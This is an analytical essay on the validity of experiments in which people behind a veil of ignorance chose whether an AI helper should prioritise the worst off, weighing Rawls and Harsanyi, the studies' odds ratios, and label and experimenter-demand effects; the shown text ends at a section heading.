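# Do people behind a veil of ignorance really want AI to help the worst off first? The validity of the experimental evidence

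## What do these studies ask people to choose?

The veil of ignorance is a way to choose a group's rules fairly by having people choose without knowing which position in the group they will hold. The American philosopher John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked what principles people would pick for their society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, gifted or not, religious or not. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, compare it to asking a friend to cut a birthday cake without telling them which slice will be theirs.

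*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried the thought experiment on real people. In these experiments, called the AI assistance studies from here on, participants chose a rule for an AI that would help some members of a group more than others. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group chose to have the AI help the worst off more often than those who did. How much we can conclude from that result depends on what the participants saw and did, and on two older predictions about what people in their place would want.

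### Two predictions about the veil

Rawls called his imagined meeting the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know general facts, including those of economics, psychology and biology, but nothing specific about themselves or their society. They do not know their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or values, or their society's history or wealth. They compare theories of justice in pairs, from a list drawn from the history of philosophy that includes several kinds of utilitarianism, and must agree unanimously on one. Each party tries to do as well as possible for themselves and for the people and causes they care about.

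Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would settle on two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The "help the worst off" option in the AI assistance studies comes from this last condition, known as the difference principle.

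One argument for the difference principle relies on maximin (short for "maximize the minimum"), the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Behind the veil, the worst outcome is being the worst-off member of society, so a person who follows maximin judges each society by how that member fares. Rawls thought this caution reasonable because people behind the veil have no evidence for estimating their odds of ending up at the top or the bottom.

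In any experiment on the veil, fairness and caution can lead people to the same choice. One participant may tell an AI to help the worst off because that seems fair, and another because they might turn out to be the worst off themselves. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned economists that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to give reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule.

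The economist Harsanyi made the opposite prediction. He had published a version of the veil in 1953, before Rawls did, and in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) he accepted the veil but rejected maximin. In his best-known counterexample, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, which carries a small risk of a fatal crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and death is worse than a dull job, so a person who follows it has to stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job.

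Harsanyi made the same case about whole societies, using the example of a doctor who has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy and the other is dying of cancer. The difference principle gives the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi thought it obvious that the dose should go to the otherwise healthy patient, who would recover fully.

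In place of maximin he had the chooser assume an equal chance of ending up as any member of the society. With *n* members, that chance is 1/*n*. If *u*₁ stands for the utility of the first member (how well off that person is, by that person's own lights), *u*₂ for the utility of the second, and so on, then the chooser's expected utility is

(1/*n*) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

and this is simply the average utility of everyone in the society. A chooser who wants the best prospects for themselves picks the society with the highest average. The worst-off member's utility counts in the sum exactly as much as anyone else's.

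Rawls objected that people behind the veil have no grounds for assigning odds. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid assigning them. If a person must choose between winning $100 if a candidate wins an election and winning $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they put the candidate's chances above or below one half. Similarly, someone who follows maximin, choosing the option with the best worst outcome, acts as if they were nearly certain to end up at the bottom, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that belief.

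Later philosophers have doubted that Rawls and Harsanyi were really arguing about probability. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces their disagreement to different moral ideals. Rawls wanted a model of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi wanted one of impersonality, in which it does not matter whose utility is whose. Buchak takes an intermediate position in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, arguing from the way people take risks that the interests of the worse off matter more than those of the better off, which is a weaker claim than that they always come first.

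Rawls meant the original position to help people work out what their own convictions about justice commit them to, not to predict what volunteers would do in a laboratory. Its parties are "artificial persons", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Weidinger and colleagues nonetheless treat his conclusion as a prediction about real people, as many economists and political scientists did before them. That prediction seems worth testing, but given the purpose of Rawls's exercise, the result can neither refute him nor prove him right.

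### Why anyone would choose rules for AI this way

Gabriel, a member of the team, took the step from societies to machines in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The paper starts from the problem of value alignment, which is how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Part of the problem is technical. The rest is deciding which values to use, and reasonable people disagree about that. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory would have no reliable way of convincing everybody else, and if they built it into a powerful technology anyway, they would be imposing it. Gabriel therefore proposes looking for a fair procedure whose results people could accept while still disagreeing about morality.

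He considers three ways designers could choose values for AI. They could look for values that people across the world already share, with human rights as the obvious candidate, though people who agree on the words may disagree about what they require. They could collect everyone's views and combine them by voting or a formula, though mathematical results show that every method of combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable. Or they could ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody can design the rules to favor themselves.

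Gabriel also guessed that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He was less confident that they would value human control over it. Since they would not know their own wealth or standing, he thought they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose by it, and so move toward principles that favor the worst off. He expected their choices to vary with the kind of AI, because a personal assistant and a public welfare system call for different rules.

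*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* (Dolan, 2023) quotes a joint statement in which three of the researchers say they wanted to test Gabriel's hypothesis about the worst off empirically. Testing one's own hypothesis is ordinary scientific practice, but it means that Gabriel, one of the people behind the experiments, had already published a view about how they would turn out.

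Weidinger and colleagues had participants choose a general principle, whereas some earlier research collected verdicts on particular cases. The best-known example of that research is the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about which people a driverless car should spare in a crash. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a dataset of thousands of verdicts, and that a principle can settle conflicts between values that a collection of verdicts leaves unresolved.

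### One session from start to finish

Study 1 recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the task took about eleven minutes. The instructions described a group of four people and a helper, which they called "an AI". Each person had a field and wanted to harvest as many trees as possible. Trees grew densely in some fields and sparsely in others, so some people could expect much larger harvests than others. The software assigned each participant to one of the four fields at random. The AI would add trees to some members' harvests, and each participant's total, including any trees the AI added, would determine their bonus payment.

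The other three people did not exist. Bots filled their places, and the researchers disclosed the deception only at the end.

Participants then read that chance had picked them, out of the whole group, to decide how the AI would behave. Nobody else in the group would ever find out who had decided. They had two options:

- **The prioritarian principle**, with a label that began "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" and made clear that this meant their position before any harvesting. Under this rule the AI helped the people in the sparse fields.
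- **The maximization principle**, with the label "Collect as many trees as possible". Dense fields offer larger harvests, so under this rule the AI helped the people who were already ahead.

A bar chart accompanied each label and displayed the harvests that the four members would end up with.

The name "prioritarian" is a little loose. Philosophers usually use it for the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which allows trade-offs. Weidinger and colleagues describe their principle as maximizing the minimum outcome, which is closer to Rawls's view. But in the real-time version of the game, the AI divided most of its help between the two poorer positions, so "the worst off" there meant roughly the bottom half of the group.

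The two philosophical predictions differ in this invented example. Without help, the fields yield 2, 4, 10 and 12 trees. The AI can add either 3 trees to each of the two sparse fields or 6 to each of the two dense ones.

| Rule for the AI | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the sparse fields | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Help the dense fields | 2 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 10 |

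A maximin chooser compares the smallest harvests, 5 trees and 2, and helps the sparse fields. A chooser who gives each field a one-in-four chance and cares only about the number of trees compares the averages, 8.5 and 10, and helps the dense fields. But Harsanyi wanted to maximize average utility, not the average number of trees. If each doubling of the harvest is worth the same to a person, so that going from 2 trees to 4 matters as much as going from 8 to 16, then helping the sparse fields also gives the higher average utility. So a vote for the prioritarian principle does not by itself show that Rawls was right about people and Harsanyi was wrong.

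Before choosing, all participants answered two comprehension questions, worth £0.25 each, about which principle went with which pattern of AI help. Weidinger and colleagues' analysis includes only those who answered both correctly. The questions came before the two arms of the experiment diverged, so neither arm's treatment could have affected who passed.

After the test, participants in the *known-position condition* learned which field was theirs and then chose a principle. Participants in the *veiled condition* chose first and learned their field afterwards. The conditions differed only in this order. Participants who knew they had a dense field could see that they would gain more under the maximization principle, and those who knew they had a sparse field could see that they would gain less. Gabriel and McKee report that people who knew their position tended to choose whichever principle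 benefited them.

This veil hides much less than Rawls's. His parties do not know their own values or their attitude to risk. Participants on Prolific knew their politics, their bank balance, their attitude to risk and their views on fairness. The only thing they did not know was how dense their field would be.

After participants chose a principle, a second bar chart showed each member's harvest for the round and the AI's contribution to it, with a blue arrow pointing to the participant's own bar. Participants were then asked an open question, "Why did you choose this principle?" Two raters who did not know which condition an answer came from later marked whether it appealed to fairness, equality or equitability, and a third rater settled their disagreements.

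The last decision of the session was hypothetical. Participants said which principle they would choose in another round if they had a particular field, which the software drew at random. Everyone now knew their position, including those who had first chosen behind the veil. Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in participants whose earlier choice had brought them help but would now deny it to them. For instance, someone who had picked the prioritarian principle and turned out to have a sparse field might now be given a dense one. If such a person repeated their choice, the researchers counted it as *reflective endorsement*. They took the idea from Rawls, who thought people would still endorse their conclusions after the veil had lifted.

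Participants then answered a short questionnaire about their willingness to take risks, political orientation (on one scale from liberal to conservative and another from left to right), age and gender. At the end, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and paid everyone the same maximum harvesting bonus, whatever they had chosen.

### Four variations, and who took part

| Study | Recruited | Analyzed | Difference from study 1 |
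|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 209 | none |
| 2 | 890 | 776 | larger sample, preregistered |
| 3 | 891 | 707 | real-time game, preregistered |
| 4 | 253 | 213 | participants know that their partners are bots |
| 5 | 235 | 196 | neutral labels for the principles |

Study 2 repeated the first session with more people and a protocol that the researchers had preregistered, or put on record in advance. They departed from the protocol only by recruiting more participants than it specified, after revising their estimate of how many they needed for the test of the second choice.

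Study 3 replaced the description with a video game, and a session took about twenty-one minutes. Participants steered a blue figure around a field and harvested trees, which grew back after five seconds. Three red figures worked the other fields and could not leave them. Their movements were recordings of people in an earlier pilot, though they looked like fellow players. A beige figure, the AI, could move between fields and harvest trees there.

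Participants in this version learned the principles from fifty-second videos of the AI at work and saw no bar charts before they chose. As an additional test, they then had to match new videos to the right principle. The round lasted one minute. About one in five people failed the comprehension questions, more than in any other study.

Studies 4 and 5 returned to the short descriptive format, each with one change. In study 4, the instructions truthfully stated that the other group members were bots. If people choose the prioritarian principle out of concern for others, fewer should choose it when the group contains no other people. In study 5, "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the two descriptive labels, so participants could distinguish the principles only by their bar charts.

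All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English. Each had completed at least 200 earlier studies on Prolific, with an approval rate of 95% or more. That requirement keeps out careless respondents, but it also fills the sample with people who have seen many experiments and may be good at guessing what a study is about. The median participant was between 35 and 44 years old, and 57.7% of the sample were women. Of the 2,508 people recruited, 2,101 passed the comprehension test and entered the analysis. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of British participants online, and said experiments like theirs should not settle the rules for AI on their own.

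Weidinger and colleagues report a difference between the two conditions in studies 1 to 4 but no significant difference in study 5, which used neutral labels. Some accounts overstate how consistent the result was. Gabriel and McKee wrote in DeepMind's announcement that the pattern emerged in all five variations, and Dolan described the effect as consistent across all five studies.

### Five doubts

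The wording of the principles and participants' self-interest could each have produced this result in people with no settled wish to help the worst off. The prioritarian label contains the word "disadvantaged", while the other label reads like a production target and does not mention who goes without. Participants did not know which field they would get, but they still wanted a good bonus, and the prioritarian principle would protect them if they were assigned a poor field.

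The choice may also have been too hypothetical to reveal much, because the trees were imaginary, the partners were bots, and the second decision had no consequences even within the game. Where money did seem to depend on the answer, the bonus was at most £1.50, so it was easy to be generous. Finally, people who sign up for research on a British website may already favor redistribution, in which case the experiments would have picked up an existing opinion.

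## Which claim has to survive: that the veil changes choices, or that most people favour the worst off?

People draw two conclusions from the AI assistance studies. The first is that the veil of ignorance changes what people choose. Veiled participants picked the prioritarian principle more often than participants who knew their field, and that difference is the *veil effect*. The second is that most people behind the veil want AI to help the worst off. This is a claim about the *veiled share*, the percentage of veiled participants who picked that principle.

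Either claim can be true without the other. If 10% of participants voted for the prioritarian option when they knew their position and 30% did behind the veil, the veil would have had a large effect, but 70% of participants behind it would still not have favoured the worst off. If 80% voted for that option in both conditions, most people would have favoured the worst off, but the veil would have had no effect.

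Weidinger and colleagues make both claims. Their main statistical test compares the conditions, but their discussion adds that "the majority of participants" behind the veil told the AI to help the least advantaged. Gabriel and McKee likewise wrote that people who did not know their position "consistently preferred" that principle.

### What each claim is good for

Anyone deciding which principles to build into an AI needs to know what share of people behind the veil choose to prioritize the worst off. In the Nautilus interview, Weidinger and Gabriel said that people behind the veil most often want the AI to do this, and called it "a good starting point" for building just systems. They argue from what most people chose to what designers should do. The veil's effect on choices can't support that argument, because a rise in support from 10% to 30% would give designers no reason to adopt a principle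 that 70% of impartial choosers had rejected.

Even if a solid majority favours the worst off behind a veil, people might choose differently when they are impartial in another way. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) reviewed questionnaires and paid laboratory experiments on how people want income distributed. They found that people's preferences behind a veil do not match their preferences as a social planner, someone who decides for a group from the outside. Many participants also rejected the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that moving some income from a richer person to a poorer one improves a distribution. They concluded that a majority of the population would not necessarily support prioritarian policies.

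The veil effect matters more to someone who wants to recommend the veil as a procedure, for example to a citizens' panel drawing up rules for a public AI system. If people choose the same thing whether or not they know their position, there is little point in hiding it from them. But a change in choices isn't enough to justify the veil, since making people toss a coin would also change their choices. The panel would need some reason to think that the veiled choices were fairer, and that depends on why people made them.

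### How large is the veil effect?

Weidinger and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't, so if 75% choose the prioritarian principle, the odds are 3 to 1. The odds ratio is the odds in the veiled condition divided by the odds in the known-position condition, and a value of 1 means no difference.

| Study | People analyzed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | *P* |
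|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 | .003 |
| 2 | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 | .002 |
| 3 | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 | .036 |
| 4 | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 | .049 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data. The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the veil had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when *P* is below .05. Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so Weidinger and colleagues adjusted both figures to reduce that risk. In study 5, which used neutral labels, the difference was not significant (*P* = .21).

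The 9.3 from study 1 stands out in the table, but it is one of the least informative numbers there because its interval runs from a moderate effect to an enormous one. Judging by the width of that interval, a study of this size could reach significance only if its estimate was about 3.7 or higher. For study 4, the threshold was about 3.5. Both thresholds are above the estimates from the two large studies. So if the true odds ratio is around 2.5, a small study will usually miss the effect, and when it does reach significance, its estimate will be too high. This happens even when researchers report everything honestly, and Weidinger and colleagues did publish the null result of study 5.

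Studies 2 and 3 deserve more weight because they had more than three times as many participants, and because their preregistration left less room to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data. A rough average of the four odds ratios, weighted by precision, is about 2.8, with the two large studies supplying more than four-fifths of the weight. Including study 5 would probably lower the average a little.

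An odds ratio of 2.6 is compatible with almost any share of people choosing the prioritarian principle behind the veil. It does not mean that 2.6 times as many people chose it there. If 10% of people who knew their position chose the principle, the ratio implies that 22% did behind the veil, and if 80% did, it implies 91%. A majority chose it behind the veil only if more than about 28% of people who knew their position did.

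### What the odds ratios compare

The article gives no percentages for participants' first choices, either by condition or by field. It also doesn't make clear which participants the odds ratios compare.

The difficulty comes from the statistical model. Weidinger and colleagues predicted each participant's choice from two things: the condition, and an interaction between condition and position, which they included to account for the effect of position on people who knew it. The natural reading is

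log-odds of a prioritarian choice = *a* + *b* × (veiled) + *c* × (known-position) × (position)

where "veiled" is 1 for people behind the veil and 0 for everyone else, and "known-position" is the reverse. The odds ratio for the veil is then *e* raised to the power *b*. It compares people behind the veil with people in the known-position condition whose position has the value zero. The article doesn't say which position that is.

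The choice of zero can greatly change the veil's estimated effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 72% of veiled participants choose the prioritarian principle, as do 80% of those who know they are in a sparse field and 20% of those who know they are in a dense one. The same choices give an odds ratio of about 10 if zero stands for a dense field, 2.6 if it is the midpoint between sparse and dense, and 0.64 if it stands for a sparse field. In the last case, the veil seems to make people *less* prioritarian.

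The text description of the chart in Gabriel and McKee's announcement gives a hint about the actual levels. It puts the veiled bar at "almost 0.75" and the control bar at "almost 0.25", but it also describes the control bar as about two times smaller, when those figures would make it about three times smaller. Shares of 75% and 25% would give an odds ratio of 9, so the chart probably shows study 1.

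But 25% is oddly low as a share of everyone in the known-position condition. Random assignment should have given about half of them a sparse field, and those people stood to gain from the prioritarian principle. If just 60% of those people voted for it, and nobody with a dense field did, the share for the whole condition would be 30%. Perhaps surprisingly many people in sparse fields voted against their own bonus, though Gabriel and McKee's account suggests otherwise. Or the bar may show the model's estimate for one particular position, in which case 9.3 overstates the contrast with the whole known-position group.

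Anyone can check, because Weidinger and colleagues deposited their data and analysis code in a public repository. A useful table would show, for each study, the percentage of prioritarian choices in each field for the known-position condition and the overall percentage for the veiled condition. Until someone publishes that table, "the majority" could mean 55% or 80%.

Even a simple comparison of the two conditions would depend partly on how the researchers built the group. In the invented example, two sparse fields and two dense ones give a known-position share of 50%. With three sparse fields and one dense, that share would rise to 65%, because more people would be voting for their own benefit. If the veiled share stayed at 72%, the odds ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.4. The veil therefore might not shift votes by the same amount in a panel with a different mix of winners and losers.

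### Has anyone else found the same thing?

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the AI assistance studies. Studies 2 to 5 can be seen as replications, but the same team ran them on the same custom-built platform, with participants from the same website. Repeating a study this way guards well against a chance result, but any flaw in the design remains unless the researchers happen to change that part, as they did with the labels in study 5. The researchers told Dolan that they would like to see whether their results hold across regions and cultures.

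The closest work on AI is *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023), which reports two studies of moral judgments about self-driving cars. Participants received personal information step by step and judged dilemmas involving the cars, but they did not choose a general rule for sharing out an assistant's help.

Research outside AI gives the veil effect mixed support. Weidinger and colleagues, summarizing earlier laboratory studies, write that the veil tends to make people give more priority to the worst off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer, however, found support for rules that combine a guaranteed minimum with some maximization. In an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, people behind the veil gave the worst off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. These findings make a veil effect in the AI assistance studies more believable,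 but they are little help in estimating its size.

Meemann, Rikker and Traub registered an experiment in April 2026, *Life Expectancy, Intragenerational Redistribution, and the Alienation Effect*, that will add evidence on the general question by comparing choices made with and without a veil. It won't directly replicate the AI result because it studies income redistribution between people with different risks of dying.

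### A bias that cancels, and one that doesn't

Both conditions used the same labels, the same two options and the same kind of participant. If any of these pushed everyone toward the prioritarian principle, it would inflate the share of people who favour the worst off, but it would not by itself explain a difference between the conditions.

Take another invented example, in which half of the people who know their position choose the prioritarian principle and the odds ratio is 2.6. The veiled share is then 72%. Now suppose that something about the task raised the log-odds of a prioritarian choice by 1.2 in both conditions. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and adding 1.2 to them multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Without the bias, the results would look like this:

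| | Known-position share | Veiled share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bias | 50% | 72% | 2.6 |
| Without the bias | 23% | 44% | 2.6 |

The bias multiplies the odds in both conditions by the same number, so it cancels out of the odds ratio. It does not cancel out of the veiled share, so the majority disappears. A bias of 1.2 is large, but in this example anything above about 0.96 would remove the majority. A well-run comparison between two conditions can therefore be good evidence for the veil effect but weak evidence about what most people want.

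Excluding participants can also shift the share of veiled participants who choose the prioritarian principle. Weidinger and colleagues excluded the 407 people, about 16% of those recruited, who got a comprehension question wrong. That was sensible, since someone who confuses the principles can't express a preference between them. But if 60% of the remaining veiled participants chose the prioritarian principle, and everyone excluded would have chosen maximization had they understood the task, the true share would be about 50%. That assumption is extreme, and the excluded people could equally have leaned the other way. The exclusions matter only if the majority is slim, and Weidinger and colleagues don't report its size.

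Careless answers, by contrast, make the veil effect look smaller than it is. If a fifth of participants in each condition clicked at random, true shares of 30% and 60% would show up as 34% and 58%, and the odds ratio would shrink from 3.5 to about 2.7. Random clicking can't create a majority on its own, because it only pulls the shares toward 50%.

A bias also fails to cancel when it is stronger in one condition than in the other. Someone who knows they have a dense field has a financial reason to choose maximization, and might pay little attention to the wording of the options. Someone behind the veil has less information to base a choice on, so the word "disadvantaged" in the prioritarian label could easily sway them more. If the label raised the log-odds by 1.2 behind the veil and by only 0.25 for people who knew their position, the label alone would produce an odds ratio of about 2.6.

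## Do the words used for the principles produce the choice?

In studies 1 to 4, the label "Collect as many trees as possible" mentions only a quantity, while the prioritarian label mentions the players "who are most disadvantaged" but not how many trees the group gives up by helping them. A participant who paid little attention to the harvests could have picked the prioritarian principle just because it sounded kinder.

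The wording could push people toward either principle. The instructions gave every group member the goal of harvesting as much as possible, so some people may have picked the maximization principle because its label repeats that goal. But "disadvantaged" is the only word in either label with much moral weight. A more even pair might read "Make the smallest harvest as large as possible" and "Make the total harvest as large as possible". In study 5, the researchers instead removed the descriptions and left only the bar charts.

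### What happened without the descriptions

The veil effect was not significant among the 196 people analyzed in study 5 (*P* = .21). Weidinger and colleagues call this a "boundary condition", a circumstance in which the effect no longer appears, and they think it suggests that people need a rich description of the principles.

Veiled participants were still more likely to mention fairness, equality or equitability when explaining their choice, with odds 2.4 times those of people who knew their position (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7). The odds ratio was 2.2 in study 1 and 2.3 in study 2, so removing the descriptions made no visible difference to this result.

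That result is odd given the null result on choices, because in study 5, as in the other studies, whether people mentioned fairness helped to predict which principle they had chosen. If the veil gets more people thinking about fairness, and those people lean toward helping the worst off, the veil should also raise the number of prioritarian choices at least a little.

### A small study can miss a real effect

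The sample may have been too small to detect the difference. The article gives only a *P* value for this comparison and leaves the odds ratio to an appendix, but we can estimate it roughly from the width of the confidence intervals in studies 1 and 4, which were about as large as study 5. If study 5 was about as precise, a *P* value of .21 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 8.

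This estimate assumes that the difference went in the same direction as in the other studies and that the correction for multiple tests did not change the *P* value. This correction leaves the largest *P* value in a set unchanged. If it did raise this *P* value, the odds ratio would be higher than 2.3. The exact figures are in the appendix and could differ from this estimate.

An odds ratio of 2.3 would put study 5 between study 3 (2.2) and study 2 (2.6), the two large studies with descriptive labels. Study 5, in which the veil effect supposedly disappeared, may therefore have found an effect of similar size but had too few participants for it to be significant. If the true odds ratio with neutral labels were 2.6, a study like this one would reach significance only about three times in ten. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the 9.3 in study 1, so it is decent evidence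 against an effect that large, but 9.3 was probably an overestimate anyway.

To show that the labels made a difference, one has to compare the odds ratios with each other, not just note that one is significant and another is not. Study 1's odds ratio of 9.3 is about 4 times 2.3, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 26, so the descriptive labels could have multiplied the veil effect many times over or done nothing to it. The same comparison with study 2 gives a ratio barely above 1. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because study 5 had its own recruits and people weren't randomly assigned to one kind of label or the other.

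### Moral reasoning, or a hint?

Weidinger and colleagues explain study 5 by arguing that people depend on words to think morally. They draw on psychologists who hold this view in general, and on a suggestion by Huang and colleagues that the veil works only if it prompts a kind of spontaneous "microphilosophizing". A bar chart may give people too little to think about in this way.

The fairness answers fit this explanation poorly, because participants without descriptions brought up fairness just as readily. They can't have needed the words to start thinking about it. Weidinger and colleagues write that people may be less likely to engage in "effectual" moral reasoning without a description, which would allow for moral reasoning that doesn't affect the choice. That is possible, but with 196 people it would be hard to tell from noise. Participants also explained their choices afterward, so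 some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

A critic would say that the descriptive label hints at the answer a decent person is supposed to give. Participants who read "most disadvantaged" would recognize that answer and give it. This would be experimenter demand, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. On this reading, study 5 is the least biased of the five experiments because it removed the hint.

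But a bar chart is not a purer measure of what people want from an AI. Someone who picks a chart chooses one pattern of harvests, perhaps because the bars look more even. A principle has to cover cases that no chart shows, and the public will debate it in words. Any citizens' panel drawing up rules for a real AI system would vote on sentences, so it hardly matters that people might choose differently without them. The serious problem would be if different reasonable descriptions of the same options led the panel to opposite decisions.

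### The same options under different labels

Capraro and Rand (2018) deliberately produced that kind of reversal in *Do the Right Thing*. In their trade-off game, one person decides how much money they and two others will get. The equal option gives each of the three 13 cents. The efficient option gives the chooser 15 cents and the others 23 and 13, which is more in total. Some participants read that they could choose "to be nice" by taking the equal option, and others read the same about the efficient option. In the first experiment, with 498 Americans, 47.2% of participants chose the equal option when it was called nice, compared with 5.6% when the efficient option was called nice.

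*Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (Tappin and Capraro, 2018) pointed out two flaws in this design. The efficient option paid the chooser 2 cents more, so some people may have chosen it just for the money. The nice option was always the one that changed the starting amounts, so it would also have attracted people who prefer acting to leaving things as they are.

Tappin and Capraro fixed both problems by giving the chooser 13 cents either way and having no starting amounts to change. Only one of the two options had a moral label, and the other was just called "Option 2". The label was either favourable, such as "be fair" for the equal option or "be generous" for the efficient one, or unfavourable, such as "be unfair" for the efficient option. People still followed the wording, and the unfavourable labels worked about as well as the favourable ones. The odds of choosing the efficient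 option were 3.55 times as high when the wording favoured it (95% interval 2.34 to 5.40).

| Experiment | People | Moral wording | Chose equal split when wording favoured it | Chose equal split when wording favoured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro and Rand, study 1 | 498 | nice or not nice | 47.2% | 5.6% |
| Capraro and Rand, study 2 | 379 | nice or not nice | 49.2% | 9.3% |
| Capraro and Rand, study 3 | 263 | more or less fair, more or less generous | 55.3% | 22.9% |
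| Tappin and Capraro | 784 | (un)fair or (un)generous, one option only | 60.1% | 30.8% |

In the last row, about 60% of people wanted the equal split under one wording, while about 69% wanted the efficient split under the other. An organization that ran only one version could have reported that most people favour equality or that most favour efficiency, depending on which wording it used.

The wording does not sway everyone, though. If nobody deliberately went against it, about 31% of Tappin and Capraro's participants would have chosen the equal split under either wording, about 40% would have chosen the efficient option under either wording, and only about 29% chose whichever option sounded better. *Do Outcomes Or Perceptions Of Morality Influence Our Sense Of Generosity?*, a popular summary of the experiment in Science Trends, also cautions that the results do not show people to be indifferent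 to outcomes.

"Be fair" is also a much blunter label than "most disadvantaged", but milder wording can matter too. *The power of moral words* (2019) describes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues using the ultimatum game. In this game, one person proposes how to split some money, and another can reject the offer at a cost to both. People rejected offers less often when the instructions called rejection "payoff reduction" than when they called it "costly punishment", even though neither phrase states what is right.

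However, Capraro and Rand list several experiments in which relabelling the dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give a stranger, made little difference. This may be because people already agree on the right thing to do in that game. When Capraro and Rand asked 369 people what was morally right, 88.8% said to give half. Participants had no such agreement about the trade-off game, where their answers depended on the wording. The choice between helping the worst off and producing the largest total looks more like the trade-off game, so wording could plausibly have a large effect on it.

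### Are participants trying to please the researchers?

Capraro and Rand describe their own labels as a deliberate experimenter demand effect, using the term broadly for any cue about what would be appropriate. Critics of the AI assistance studies usually mean, more narrowly, that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and try to oblige.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tested how far people change their behaviour to oblige researchers, using 11 classic tasks and around 19,000 participants. Some participants read that the researchers expected people with their instructions to do more of something, and others read that the researchers expected less. These hints moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is at most about 6.5 percentage points for a choice between two options. When the researchers instead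 asked participants to do them a favour by acting a certain way, the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, according to the World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects*. That could shift a two-way choice by as much as 30 points.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) replicated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the size of the effects. Even participants who were paid to respond in line with the hypothesis did not consistently do so.

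*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, relays an objection from the researcher Sood that people who aren't paying attention can't pick up a hint. He had found a lot of careless answering among online workers even after requiring a completion rate of at least 95%, so the similar requirement in the AI assistance studies doesn't guarantee that participants answered carefully. But those studies also dropped everyone who failed the comprehension test, so the remaining participants were probably more alert to hints than the average survey participant. The reassuring results may therefore apply less well to those studies.

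Even so, participants' wish to please researchers doesn't look strong enough to explain the results of the trade-off game. When researchers stated what they expected, behaviour moved by a few percentage points. Tappin and Capraro shifted choices by 29 points by attaching a few words to one option, without stating any expectation. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the label didn't work only by changing participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted.

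The label apparently changed people's view of what is right. Of the people Capraro and Rand asked for a moral judgment, 76.8% considered the equal option right when it was the "nice" one, and 86.4% considered the efficient option right when that was the nice one. People who follow the label also seem to be doing more than complying. In the second experiment, participants also had 10 cents that they could share with a stranger. Those who had chosen the nice option gave away more of this money than those who had not, 40.1% against 18.7% when the equal option was nice and 30.0% against 17.2% when the efficient option was. However, giving to a stranger in an experiment may also be a way of doing what the researchers seem to want.

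Perhaps people follow moral wording to look good to others. Capraro, Jordan and Tappin tested this in four preregistered experiments with 9,601 people, reported in *Does observability amplify sensitivity to moral frames?* Some participants knew that a partner in a later game would see their choice in the trade-off game. Being observed did not significantly increase the effect of the moral wording. This is evidence against the idea that people follow the wording mainly to look good, although the observer was a partner rather than a researcher.

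Weidinger and colleagues are probably right that words affect moral thinking and not just what people are willing to admit, but that doesn't make their result more secure. Capraro and Rand's participants readily saw efficiency as the moral choice when the wording suggested it. The AI assistance studies never gave the maximization principle similarly favorable wording, such as "Do the most good for the whole group".

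### A veil effect with no moral words

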